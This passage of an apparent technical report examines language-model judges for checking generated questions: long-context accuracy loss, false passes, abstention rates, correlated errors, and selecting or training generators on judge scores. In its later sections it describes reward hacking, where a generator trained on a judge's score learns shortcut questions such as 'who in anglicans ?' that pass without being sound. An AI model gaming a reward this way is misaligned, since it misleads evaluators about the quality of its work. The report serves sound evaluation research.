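*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Overall scores for lengths up to 1 million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than those for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with its reasoning mode off lost 60.5%. Some of the loss may be due to truncation, since the researchers cut the middle out of any input too long for a model's context window.

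The models' scores fell most on tasks that involved finding information. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving one of several similar items fell from 88 to 47, and its score for finding the documents relevant to a question fell from 75 to 31. It still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in a long prompt. A judge has to find information, so a good overall long-context score does not prove that a model will judge long documents well.

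Accuracy can fall well before a text reaches a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy dropped by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3% to 12%. A judge that does this will more often make up an answer when it should reply "unanswerable".

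*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from the prompt. Most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material and 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. Length explains only part of the drop, because tasks with more material are also harder in other ways. Giving the models more time to reason helped more on the long tasks than on the short ones.

Researchers disagree about why longer inputs hurt performance. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the problem to finding the evidence. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models' performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the evidence. Performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question.

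Small judges can have trouble with much shorter texts. In *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering*, Bhat, Meng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write questions about sections of Wikipedia articles and several models answer them. GPT-4 then rated the answers. On questions written from summaries of the sections, Alpaca, a small open model, got clearly lower ratings once the text exceeded 1,024 tokens, while ChatGPT's ratings stayed steady up to the 2,000-token maximum. On questions written directly from the sections, the larger version of Alpaca averaged 2.27 out of 3 without the text and 2.09 with it.

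#### When the question and the evidence share few words

Many long-context tests hide a sentence, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask about it in similar words. A model can do well by searching the text for the question's words. NoLiMa, a 2025 test, removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

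*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives the accuracy of two small models on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary task | 86% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 37% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary task | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 31% | 4% |

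On the ordinary task, both models keep almost nine tenths of their accuracy. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half of its accuracy and Qwen3-4B loses nearly all. The paper's method, which changes how a model handles word positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29%, still below the unmodified model's score at 4,000 tokens.

With a judge like these, a generator can raise its score by copying the document's wording. "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" and the Dresden question are both valid, but a small judge is much more likely to find the evidence for the first. Teachers might well prefer the second, because a student can't answer it by matching words.

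These results matter in practice because small models are attractive as judges, being cheap to run on thousands of questions. The strongest models lose much less, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in ATLAS, and newer models have come out since that test. Length is probably a minor problem for a leading model when the text is an article or a chapter, but its effect is still worth measuring for a whole book or a large collection of documents.

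### Scientific papers as a test case

In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) tested whether models can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They collected 579 questions that reviewers had asked about 208 scientific papers, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. In nearly all cases, the paper's own authors either answered the question and highlighted the evidence or marked the question as unanswerable. The answerability test used 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions, and the models had to answer each one or reply "No Answer".

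The researchers varied how much of the paper each model received. It got either only the paragraphs with the highlighted evidence, the 10 to 100 paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, or the full text. One of the models, Llama-3 8B, came in two versions, the original with a window of 8,000 tokens and one that the researchers had extended to 32,000. The table gives recall on the answerable questions, which here means the share that the model tried to answer:

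| Text provided | Llama-3, 8,000 tokens | Llama-3, 32,000 tokens | GPT-4o, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence paragraphs only | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Top 10 paragraphs | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Top 20 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Top 50 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Top 100 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Full text | – | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The table omits the published full-text result for the 8,000-token version because all nine of its figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 with 50 paragraphs. The match is probably a copying error.

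The 8,000-token version tried to answer 40% of the answerable questions with 10 paragraphs but only 18% with 50. Truncation probably isn't the main reason, because the share had already fallen to 25% with 20 paragraphs, which would fit into 8,000 tokens unless they were unusually long, at about 400 tokens each on average. The search program had ranked the extra paragraphs as less relevant, and adding them seems to have made the model more likely to reply "No Answer" whether or not a question was answerable. The share of unanswerable questions that got this reply also rose, from 74% to 84%. An evaluator using this judge might wrongly conclude that the generator had started writing unanswerable questions.

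The larger window helped, but the extended version also dropped from 0.48 with 10 paragraphs to 0.26 with 100. It did better with the full text, at 0.38, even though 100 paragraphs would cover most or all of many papers. This may be because the full text keeps the paragraphs in their original order.

Length can't be the whole cause, since the original Llama-3 tried to answer only 45% of the answerable questions even when it received just the evidence. Some of the highlighted paragraphs weren't enough on their own, for example because they used an abbreviation defined earlier in the paper. Baumgärtner and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-3.5's worst answers based on the highlighted evidence and found this problem in 11% of them. Missing context may also explain why GPT-4o did better with 50 paragraphs than with the evidence alone.

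High recall isn't proof of good reading comprehension either, because a model can achieve it by trying to answer almost every question. Given the full text, Mistral 7B tried to answer 97% of the answerable questions but recognised only 6% of the unanswerable ones.

### Longer windows, retrieval and splitting

The simplest remedy is a judge with a larger context window, which prevents truncation but not the drop in accuracy on long texts that fit in the window. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* suggests having the model first write out the relevant evidence, then answer from it. This turns a long task into a short one if the model finds the evidence. It also gives the evaluator a record of what the judge relied on.

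**Retrieval.** A search program can select the passages most relevant to the question and give the judge only those. In PeerQA, most models wrote better answers from retrieved paragraphs than from the full text, though GPT-4o did about equally well with both. But the search program can miss evidence that even a perfect judge would need. The best one placed an average of 67% of the evidence paragraphs in its top ten, or 69% when the researchers added the paper's title to each paragraph.

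The search should use only the question. Adding the target answer would find more of the evidence, but it would also give the judge passages that contain the target even when the question is faulty, which makes a false pass more likely. If the generator logs which passage each question came from, the evaluator can include that passage in what the judge receives.

**Splitting.** The evaluator can also divide the document into pieces, ask the question about each piece, and pass the question if any answer matches the target. A 6,000-token document makes 12 pieces of 500 tokens. Nothing is cut, but a faulty question now gets 12 chances to pass. If the judge wrongly gives the target answer 5% of the time on each piece, and these errors are independent, the false-pass rate is

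$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} = 0.46$$

The true-pass rate also rises, but by much less. Suppose the judge has an 80% chance of answering correctly from the piece with the evidence, and a 5% chance of giving the target answer by luck from each of the other 11 pieces. A sound question then passes 89% of the time. The difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates is 43 percentage points, compared with 75 for a single piece that contains the evidence.

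A judge that reliably replies "unanswerable" when a piece lacks the evidence reduces this problem. With a false answer rate of 1% per piece, the false-pass rate for 12 pieces is 11%. Another option is to keep only the judge's most confident answer and compare it with the target. A faulty question then has one chance to pass instead of 12, but a confident wrong answer from an irrelevant piece can replace the right one.

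Splitting doesn't work for questions that need evidence from several pieces. The question about John Stoltenberg's magazine, for example, depends on two sentences. If they are in different pieces, the judge never gets both together, and the question fails unless the judge guesses the answer or learned it in training. Two facts placed at random in 12 equal pieces have a 1 in 12 chance of landing in the same piece. Overlapping the pieces helps only when the facts are close together.

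In PeerQA, 30% of the questions had evidence in more than one place. Splitting the text would probably harm a smaller share, because the separate passages sometimes repeated the same information, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found no consistent difference in performance on these questions. For questions that do combine facts, the judge can take notes on each piece and then answer from all the notes together. It may still leave out a fact whose relevance only becomes clear from a later piece.

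### Measuring the loss from length

To find out how much a judge loses because of length, an evaluator can run the same questions twice, once with only the evidence passage and once with the full text. The difference between the two pass rates estimates the length loss. Suppose that people have confirmed 200 questions as sound, and the judge gives these results:

| | Passes with full text | Fails with full text |
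|---|---|---|
| **Passes with evidence passage** | 116 | 48 |
| **Fails with evidence passage** | 6 | 30 |

The judge passes 164 questions (82%) with the evidence passage and 122 (61%) with the full text. The length loss is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 28. Length doesn't explain the 30 questions that fail both times. They may be too hard for the judge, or the program that compares the answers may have rejected correct answers.

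People should use the full text to check that the questions are sound, because the evidence passage alone can hide an ambiguity. The evidence passage also has to make sense on its own, so it should include any definitions it depends on. Without them the loss will look too small, or even negative, as it would for GPT-4o in PeerQA.

Sorting the full-text results by where the evidence appears helps identify the cause. If nearly all questions pass up to a certain point in the document and almost none pass after it, the program is probably cutting the text there. A gradual decline, or a dip in the middle, suggests that the judge receives the whole text but uses parts of it poorly. The evaluator can also ask the judge to cite the sentence that supports its answer, as *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* does in its version of NoLiMa. If the judge cites the wrong sentence, it probably didn't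 find the evidence, and retrieval may help. If it cites the right sentence but still answers incorrectly, a better search program won't fix that.

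## When the judge passes bad questions

A judge sometimes gives the target answer even when the text doesn't answer the question or the correct answer is different. Each of these false passes raises the pass rate and lets a faulty question into the exam or the training data.

There are four main ways this can happen. The questions in this table are all faulty for the Warsaw passage, which says that the city has "some of" the best medical facilities in Poland, but a judge could still answer "Warsaw":

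| What the judge does | Faulty question | Why it may answer "Warsaw" | With stronger judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | What is the capital of Poland? | The passage doesn't say, but the judge learned it in training | More common |
| Uses a cue | Which Polish city has the country's largest hospital? | Warsaw is the only city in the passage | Less common |
| Repairs the question | Where is the Children's Memorial Health Institute not located? | The judge ignores "not" | No steady trend |
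| Shares the generator's misreading | Which city has the best medical facilities in Poland? | Both models overlook "some of" | Fewer mistakes, but more of them shared |

### Memory and cues

The simplest way to see how much a judge relies on the text is to remove it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the questions from RACE, a collection of school reading tests, without the passages. Random guessing among the four options would get 25% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, got 67%, and the others got between 47% and 56%. Among those ten, ability made little difference, and even the small Qwen2.5-7B got 53%.

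QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, has the same problem. For 50% of its questions, at least two of three models answered correctly without the article. Random guessing would have produced that result for 16% of them.

A model can answer correctly without the article because it knows the subject or because the wrong options look wrong. To measure how much the wrong options help, Eltahir and colleagues gave the articles back and combined the options for five questions about the same article into one list of 20. A model that has found the answer in the article should still pick it from the longer list, but a model that was ruling out three weak options can no longer rely on that. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. When the wrong options came from other articles, every model did at least as well as on the original questions, so the length of the list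 didn't cause the drops.

A strong judge that has the text seldom needs to eliminate options, but it can also answer more questions from memory. Questions without options contain fewer cues, though a judge can still guess the answer if the passage has only one date or one city. This is probably why SpanBERT was confident in "1922" as the birth year of a book.

### Text informativity

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, turned the comparison with and without the text into a score. *Guessability* is the share of correct answers from capable readers who haven't seen the text. They measure answerability as the share of correct answers from the same readers once they have it. The difference is the *text informativity*:

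$$\text{text informativity} = \text{answerability} - \text{guessability}$$

If readers get 90% right with the text and 65% without it, the text informativity is 0.25.

The study used 50 short German news texts that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle had simplified for language learners. Each text came with three human-written multiple-choice questions, and Llama 2 and GPT-4 each wrote three more. Most questions had three options, and more than one could be correct, so the researchers scored every option separately as true or false. Random guessing is then right half the time, so readers who guessed without the text and made no mistakes with it would produce a text informativity of 0.5.

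Six native German speakers, all students or recent graduates, worked through ten of the texts. For each text, they first guessed the answers to one writer's questions. Then they read the text, answered the questions from all three writers, and rated each question from 1 to 5. Llama 2 and GPT-4 answered the questions for all 50 texts, with and without the text, seeing one option at a time. The table gives the text informativity, with 95% intervals in brackets:

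| Who wrote the questions | Answered by people | Answered by Llama 2 | Answered by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.294 (0.220–0.367) | 0.216 (0.161–0.272) | 0.267 (0.219–0.316) |
| Llama 2 | 0.187 (0.115–0.262) | 0.160 (0.109–0.213) | 0.129 (0.082–0.178) |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 (0.193–0.328) | 0.253 (0.204–0.302) | 0.227 (0.187–0.269) |

The human-written questions rank first when people or GPT-4 answer. GPT-4's questions rank first only when Llama 2 answers, and the intervals overlap, so this may be due to chance. Llama 2's questions rank last in every column, including the one where Llama 2 answers.

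The human-written questions were the hardest to guess. Many were about the text's main idea or a particular point in it, and several options could seem plausible to someone who hadn't read it. Llama 2 and GPT-4 wrote fewer questions like this. The easiest questions to guess were about well-known events, so anyone who follows the news could answer them.

People's ratings didn't reflect this weakness. Raters gave GPT-4's questions the top mark 84 times out of 180, far more often than they gave it to human-written questions. Higher-rated questions tended to be more answerable, but the ratings had no clear relationship with guessability.

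Säuberli and Clematide also checked whether the models answered as people do. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When given the text, GPT-4's agreement with people averaged 0.724, compared with 0.683 among people and 0.651 for Llama 2. These figures come from only 93 answer options. One of the six people averaged 0.729, so GPT-4 was within the human range. Without the text, agreement was low for everyone, at 0.185 for GPT-4 and 0.136 among people.

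GPT-4 was more accurate than people both with and without the text. Its accuracy with the text would therefore overstate how answerable the questions were for people, and subtracting its accuracy without the text removes part of that excess. The subtraction can't detect a question whose correct option copies a sentence from the text, because answering it requires having the text but not understanding it. Säuberli and Clematide report the score only for whole sets of questions, because one model's answers provide too little information about a single question.

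### Counting only those who didn't know the answer

Moon, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions*, proposed a score for single questions. *Knowledge-dependent answerability* (KDA) is the share of test-takers who get a question right after seeing the relevant fact, among those who got it wrong before. If $r_j$ is 1 when test-taker $j$ is right without the fact and 0 otherwise, and $r'_j$ is the same with the fact, then

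$$\text{KDA} = \frac{\sum_j (1 - r_j)\, r'_j}{\sum_j (1 - r_j)}$$

Test-takers who already know the answer drop out of both sums, so their correct answers don't raise the score. Suppose that ten models answer three questions, and any model that is right without the fact is also right with it:

| Right without the fact | Right with the fact | Text informativity | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
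| 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The question in the second row would have a pass rate of 90%, but only one of the two models that needed the fact could use it. The last row shows that KDA leaves out correct guesses but doesn't penalise them. Eight of ten models could answer that question without the fact, yet it gets a full score based on only the other two. If all ten could, the formula would divide zero by zero. Moon and colleagues avoid this with a second version that uses the model's probability of the correct option instead of marking its answer right or wrong.

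In a test of the score, 116 students and 18 language models answered science questions with and without the facts. The students answered 480 questions in total. The models' KDA correlated with the students' at 0.80, or 0.74 for the version with probabilities. Most of this agreement came from OpenBookQA, one of the three datasets, where the correlations were 0.71 and 0.73. On the other two datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and students who had the fact got 96–99% of the questions right, which left little variation to predict. Part of the overall correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets.

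Science teachers accepted 82% of the questions that scored above 0.8 on the probability version, but they often disagreed with each other about which questions were usable (average kappa 0.20).

Showing the fact can also hide a flaw in the question. Moon and colleagues give the example of a question about which option is liquid at 20°C. The options include both water and orange juice, the target is "water", and the fact is "Water is a liquid at 20 Celsius". The fact leads everyone to "water", so the question scores well despite having two correct answers. KDA also did not predict which questions teachers would find hard to read. Difficult vocabulary can confuse a student without affecting a language model's answers.

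### Repairing the question

Language models are good at working out what a badly written question means. In one example from Mohammadshahi and colleagues, the generated question was "cost of wooden shutters", and the passage gave a price of $20 to $200 per pair of panels. RQUGE scored the question 4.81 out of 5, while people gave its grammar 1.66 out of 3. Mohammadshahi and colleagues explain that the question-answering model focuses on meaning and can handle a missing question word.

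It's debatable whether this is a false pass, since the passage does give the cost and most readers would understand the question. Someone collecting search queries might keep it, but an examiner would have to rewrite it. Either way, the score doesn't reflect the problem with the wording.

In more serious cases, the judge answers a question that the generator didn't write. Mohammadshahi and colleagues took a question about the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and changed "Kuznets" to "Piketty". The passage doesn't mention a Piketty curve, and it mentions Thomas Piketty only as an economist who challenges the hypothesis. RQUGE still gave the altered question 4.65.

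*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) has a similar example from SQuAD 2.0. The passage says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The passage does not answer this question, but Ministral 3B, a small model, leaned slightly towards answering it. If a generator had produced the question by accidentally leaving out a "not", a judge that overlooked the difference would answer "Labour" and pass it. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes failures of this kind as a model answering a different question from the one it received.

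A confidence threshold may not catch bad questions. According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model's uncertainty about its answer is separate from whether the question can be answered, and detecting an unanswerable question takes a different signal. This held for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

#### How often models decline

The strongest evidence that ability alone doesn't solve this comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included false premises, missing information and the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. Larger versions of Llama were hardly any better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. The reasoning-trained models often invented the missing information,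 and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

Some newer models do better. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct option from two of every five QuALITY questions and told the models that they could answer "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option for 17% of these questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash for 28% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for 70%. Seven of the eight open-weight models, including one with 120 billion parameters, did so for 87% to 100%. The models had reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so these figures don't show how more reasoning would affect the results.

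Gemini 3.6 Flash and Flash-Lite were both 75% accurate on the questions that still had an answer. An evaluator who compared them only on those questions would have no reason to prefer either, but Flash-Lite might pass far more faulty questions as a judge. The subject also matters, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of wrong answers rose from 17% on QuALITY to 38% on graduate-level science questions.

Listing "none of these" as an option, much like letting a judge reply "unanswerable", lowered the rates to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models then also declined more questions that had an answer.

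A model that declines often isn't necessarily good at spotting faults. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, asked eight models 194 questions about findings from Arctic research. Every question had an option to abstain. In one version the correct answer was among the options, and in the other a wrong answer took its place. These are the shares of responses in which five of the models abstained:

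| Model | Correct answer present | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Astra abstained most when no option was correct, but it also abstained on most questions that had a correct option. Across the eight models, removing the correct option raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The models didn't have the research papers, so a judge with the text should find it easier to tell that an answer is missing. No expert checked the questions, and some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

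### Sharing the generator's mistake

A question with a wrong target can still pass if the judge misreads the text in the same way as the generator.

Models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because the key contained some of their mistakes. A judge that checks a generator's targets has the same bias, because it passes wrong targets that match its own mistakes.

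Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found this pattern in current models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was 0.07.

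We can use these figures to estimate how often a judge would repeat a generator's mistake. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Dividing by $e_1$ gives the share of the generator's mistakes that the judge repeats:

| Generator and judge | Both wrong | Share of the generator's mistakes repeated |
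|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 16% | 47% |
| Two leading models | 5% | 60% |
| Leading generator, small judge | 4% | 45% |

Two leading models share fewer mistakes in total because each makes fewer. But when a leading generator does make a mistake, another leading model is less likely to catch it than the table's small judge is, although the small judge is wrong about a third of the time.

These numbers are only a rough guide, since choosing between two responses is a different task from answering a question about a passage. With two choices, a judge that guesses at random repeats half of the generator's mistakes. When the judge has to write an answer, an unrelated mistake will rarely match the generator's wrong answer, so a judge with different weaknesses should help more.

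### Three checks for false passes

One check is to run the judge again without the text. Suppose the judge passes 620 of 1,000 questions with the text and answers 150 of those correctly without it. People should look at a sample of the 150 to see whether the text contains the answer. If it does, the question may be good training data, even if it's useless for testing whether a student has read the text.

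The prompt has to require a guess, or the judge may decline to answer and its score may understate how well it can answer without the text. When Säuberli and Clematide removed the text, Llama 2 often replied that it was difficult to say, so they compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" instead.

This check can't find cues in the text itself, such as a passage with only one city. To find those, the evaluator can delete just the sentences with the evidence and run the judge again. If the judge still gives the target answer, it isn't relying on the evidence.

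An evaluator can test the judge with deliberately broken questions, using the error categories in *ErrEval*, by Fu and colleagues, as a guide. The evaluator can remove an essential word, add a claim that contradicts the passage, ask for information the passage lacks, or pair a good question with the wrong target. People should confirm that each change makes the question faulty. The judge's false-pass rate for each kind of fault is the share of those questions it passes. If it passes 20 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 12% to 28%.

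Mohammadshahi and colleagues tested RQUGE on 1,250 paraphrases of good questions and 1,250 broken versions. Given one of each at random, RQUGE scored the paraphrase higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The figure was 76% for questions with a reversed meaning but only 57% for those with a swapped name. For questions with a pronoun of the wrong gender, such as "What did Joseph Haas say in hers email?", it was 37%, so RQUGE usually scored the broken version higher. The overall figure mostly reflects reversed meanings, which made up 1,000 of the 1,250 broken questions, so it's best to report each kind separately.

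The test should also include the intact questions. Otherwise a judge that declines nearly everything would appear to be excellent at finding faults.

**A judge from another model family** at least avoids having a model check its own mistakes, but choosing a model from a different company doesn't ensure that the two make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The evaluator should measure the overlap by taking questions where people have found the target to be wrong and counting how many each judge passes.

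A majority vote among several judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

A second judge is more useful for finding questions that people should check than for scoring. Hossain and colleagues estimate that six leading models provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small models raises this to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. An evaluator could therefore keep the strongest judge's verdict as the score and have people check a sample of the questions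 that it passes but a weaker, unrelated judge fails. Many of these will be sound questions that were too hard for the weaker judge, but the sample may also include mistakes that the strongest judge shares with the generator.

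## What happens when questions are selected or trained on the score

People who score questions with a judge usually want to act on the scores. They can filter out questions that fail, keep the highest-scoring of several candidates for each target answer, or train the generator with the score as its reward. The judge's mistakes do the least harm in filtering and the most in training, so a judge that is good enough for filtering may be useless for training.

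Suppose that out of every 1,000 questions a generator writes, 700 are sound, 290 are faulty in ordinary ways, and 10 have an odd wording that always fools the judge and scores higher than any sound question. The judge passes 80% of the sound questions and 20% of the ordinary faulty ones. The share of oddly worded questions in the final set then depends on how the evaluator uses the score:

| Use of the score | Oddly worded questions in the final set |
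|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Discard the failures | 1.6% |
| Keep the best of 5 candidates | 5% |
| Keep the best of 50 candidates | 39% |
| Train the generator on the score | Can approach 100% |

Filtering leaves 628 questions, and only 10 of them have the odd wording. If the evaluator keeps the best of $n$ candidates, it picks an oddly worded question whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. Unlike selection, training changes what the generator writes. After each batch, the kinds of question that received above-average rewards become more likely, and this can continue until the generator writes little else. Training may also lead the generator to use faulty wordings that it almost never produced before.

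An audit before training would reveal little of the problem. A random sample of 300 questions would include about 90 faulty ones, three of them with the odd wording, and the measured false-pass rate would be about 23%. Once training has made nearly every question use that wording, the false-pass rate is close to 100%, but the overall pass rate looks excellent.

### Training on the judge's answers

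Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, ran an early test of training on the score. They first trained a generator to imitate the human-written questions in SQuAD, giving it each passage with the target answer marked. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, comparing several rewards. One was the F1 score of the answer that QANet, a 2018 reading model, gave to the generated question. Another used a language model to favor more predictable wording, as a stand-in for fluency. A third used a classifier that estimated whether a person had written the question.

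When QANet's F1 was the only reward, it rose by 3.9 points, but the generator had learned a shortcut. One passage traces Methodist beliefs to the writings of the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", and the target answer is the two names. Before reinforcement learning, the generator wrote "which two methodist can be traced to the church 's founders?", which is clumsy but does ask about the founders. Afterwards it wrote "who in anglicans ?" The word "who" indicates that the answer is a person, and "anglicans" comes right after the two names in the passage. These two clues were apparently enough for QANet to find the answer.

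A generator could also raise its fluency reward without writing better questions. One trained on that reward alone repeated the phrase "according to the writings of the church 's founders" over and over, because the language model gave it a high probability.

Combining the two rewards seemed to fix both problems. The judge's F1 still rose, by 2.0 points, and the language model found the wording more predictable than before. But three people rated 300 questions from 1 to 5, and their ratings went the other way:

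| Questions from | Change in the judge's F1 | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before reinforcement learning | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Generator trained on judge and language model | +2.0 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Generator trained on all rewards, including the classifier | +1.3 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| People | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Hosking and Riedel then compared the scores with the ratings question by question. The judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.439 with rated relevance. Low scores predicted the lowest human rating well, but the scores did not clearly separate the better questions. Good questions usually scored well, but unintelligible ones could also score high.

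A hypothetical judge shows how this can happen. Suppose questions are spread equally across five quality levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the judge passes 10% of those at level 1 and 80% of those at every other level. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.42 with quality, close to the real figure, even though it passes level 2 questions as often as level 5 questions. A generator trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid level 1 questions, but improving questions beyond level 2 would not increase its reward. Any trick that made every question pass would get a higher average reward than writing excellent questions, which pass only 80% of the time.

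### Choosing among candidates

Mohammadshahi and colleagues got a better result when they used RQUGE to select questions. Their generator produced a set of different questions for each target answer and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each. They then selected the question with the highest RQUGE score from the top 5 or the top 50. The two questions about King Harold's death came from this experiment. The generator ranked the faulty question about when Harold was killed first, while RQUGE scored the sound question highest among 50 candidates.

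People rated the selected questions for 250 SQuAD examples on grammar, answerability and relevance, and each question's score was the sum of these ratings. Questions picked from 5 candidates scored 7.49% higher on average than the generator's first choice. Questions picked from 50 scored 1.1% lower than those picked from 5, but the difference was not significant. The 250 examples excluded cases in which every method picked the same question, so the average gain over all questions would be smaller.

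The made-up judge would produce the same pattern. A random candidate has an average quality of 3.0. Choosing at random among the candidates that pass raises the average to 3.42, because most level 1 questions fail. With five candidates, there is already more than a 99% chance that at least one passes. Another 45 candidates add almost nothing, because the judge can't tell which of the passing questions is best.

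The two studies are therefore compatible. RQUGE was only used to choose among questions from a generator trained to imitate people, and few of these are likely to resemble "who in anglicans ?" Training could move Hosking and Riedel's generator towards such questions, which is why they suggested using the scores for filtering or ranking instead. But the RQUGE study also had a newer judge and a better generator, and neither study used the same judge for both selection and training, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the judge. The questions from Xie and colleagues' generator became less answerable when they trained it on SpanBERT's confidence, which is further evidence that training on a score is riskier than selecting with it.

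#### Selected questions as training data

Mohammadshahi and colleagues also tested whether the selected questions were useful for training a question-answering model. They took passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches, and used a program to pick out names and similar short phrases as target answers. The generator wrote several questions for each target, and they used RQUGE to choose one. They then took a small model already trained on SQuAD, trained it further on the chosen questions, and tested it on MS MARCO.

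On average, its F1 was 18.3% higher and its exact-match score 22.2% higher, in relative terms, than with the best alternative way of choosing the questions. The alternatives included the generator's own ranking and two other automatic metrics.

This is good evidence that the selected questions usually matched their target answers, which matters most for training data. It is weaker evidence that a teacher would want them, since RQUGE also gives high scores to badly worded questions such as "cost of wooden shutters". Selection also favours questions that RQUGE's judge can answer, so the smaller model may be learning mainly what the judge can already do. It tends to remove sound questions that are too hard for the judge, which may be the ones a stronger model would need.

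### Rewarding questions that are neither easy nor impossible

In 2025 several groups began training a generator and a question-answering model together, a method known as *self-play*. The question-answering model, or *solver*, replaces the judge, and its success rate determines the generator's reward. The solver also learns from the generated questions. The generator is meant to produce useful practice problems, so a question that the solver always answers correctly has little value.

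Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start from one language model and make two copies, which become the generator and the solver. The generator writes mathematics problems without any source text. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the generator's reward is

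$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. Before the penalty, five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn 0.

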